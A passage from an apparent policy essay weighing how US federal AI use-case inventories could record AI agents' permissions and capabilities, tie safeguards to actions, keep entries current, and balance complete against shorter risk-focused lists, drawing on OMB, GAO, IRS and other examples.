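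Asking agencies whether a person approves an agent's actions would be less reliable than asking what the agent has permission to do. NIST's specialists warn in their post that people who receive too many requests from an agent start to click "allow" without thinking. An agency could truthfully report that an official approves every letter, even if the official approves 400 a day. Permissions are easier to verify because an auditor can compare the agency's answer with the settings on the agent's account.

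Asking four more questions about each of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory would require more than 14,000 answers, and agencies already leave many fields blank. The extra work might be modest at an agency like the IRS, which requires staff to document a model's type, inputs, outputs and data before putting it into operation. Agencies could also take some answers from their account systems. To avoid helping attackers, they could publish only a general description of what an agent can do, such as "can change claims records", and give the names of the databases to OMB.

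OMB could go further and make the safeguards depend on what an AI tool can do. Schuett's proposal to regulate the sources of risk supports this because it counts capabilities among the possible sources. An agency might then have to apply the safeguards to any AI that can stop a payment, alter an official record or write to a member of the public without approval. For those actions, the agency could no longer avoid the safeguards by arguing that an official signs the final decision. The coding agent would also need safeguards if it could alter the claims database.

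A rule based on actions would cover many harmless tools, such as a chatbot that emails appointment reminders. OMB could exclude actions that are trivial or easy to reverse, but officials would disagree about which actions those are. The rule would also miss AI that only gives advice. A risk score such as COMPAS takes no action itself, and the claims agent would not be covered if officials sent its letters. OMB would therefore also need to keep the principal-basis test, or it would exempt some of the tools that affect people most.

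Agencies could also report a tool again whenever its functions change, since a supplier may turn a summariser into an agent between inventories. Canada has a similar rule for its impact assessments. IRS policy requires staff to update an inventory entry when the tool's purpose, status, risks or benefits change, and to check the entry at least once a year.

The IRS's experience suggests that such a policy is not enough. GAO found many incomplete entries, and the IRS kept a single entry for its audit-selection model after two more business units adopted it. GAO's AI framework calls for an assessment before an agency expands a use beyond its original context.

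A requirement to update entries might work better if it were tied to something that already needs approval. For example, when someone asks IT staff to let a claims tool write to claimants, the staff could delay access until the agency's AI officials have reviewed the tool's entry. To keep the work manageable, agencies could review only new permissions, new purposes or new groups of people affected, rather than routine updates. But a caseworker can start asking an existing assistant to recommend denials without requesting new permission, so IT staff would have no reason to notice.

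### Would shorter lists work better?

Every extra question adds work for offices that already struggle with the current form. The quality reviews that the IRS suspended were slow because reviewers had to meet the people responsible for each use to understand it. An agency in that position might protect more people by thoroughly testing its ten most consequential tools than by perfecting 126 inventory entries.

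OMB has partly adopted this approach through consolidated reporting, but the inventory is still long. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports that it grew sharply in 2025 even though OMB had streamlined its requirements.

California limits its published inventory to high-risk systems. Its first count was zero, which showed that a short list depends on agencies judging risk correctly before they report anything. An agency that replies only "no" also gives an auditor very little to check. The Dutch policy of registering the riskiest systems first has the same weakness, because each ministry rates its own systems.

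GAO prefers a complete internal inventory. It considers reporting every use the first step towards making sure high-impact uses meet OMB's requirements, and argues that this is especially important when an agency must decide where to spend limited resources.

A full list can also save money. GAO found that five IRS business units were using AI to extract data from paper tax forms, with at least six separate uses bought from different suppliers. Officials who had built a tool to identify issues for audit said they might have avoided starting from scratch if they had known sooner about a similar one elsewhere in the agency.

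Agencies could keep a brief internal entry for every tool and a detailed one for the riskiest. The bare entries that the IRS accepted in 2025 were quick to write, but they didn't show which tools needed closer attention. An extra line on what each tool can change and whom it can contact would have made it much easier to tell an agent that handles claims from one that books meeting rooms.
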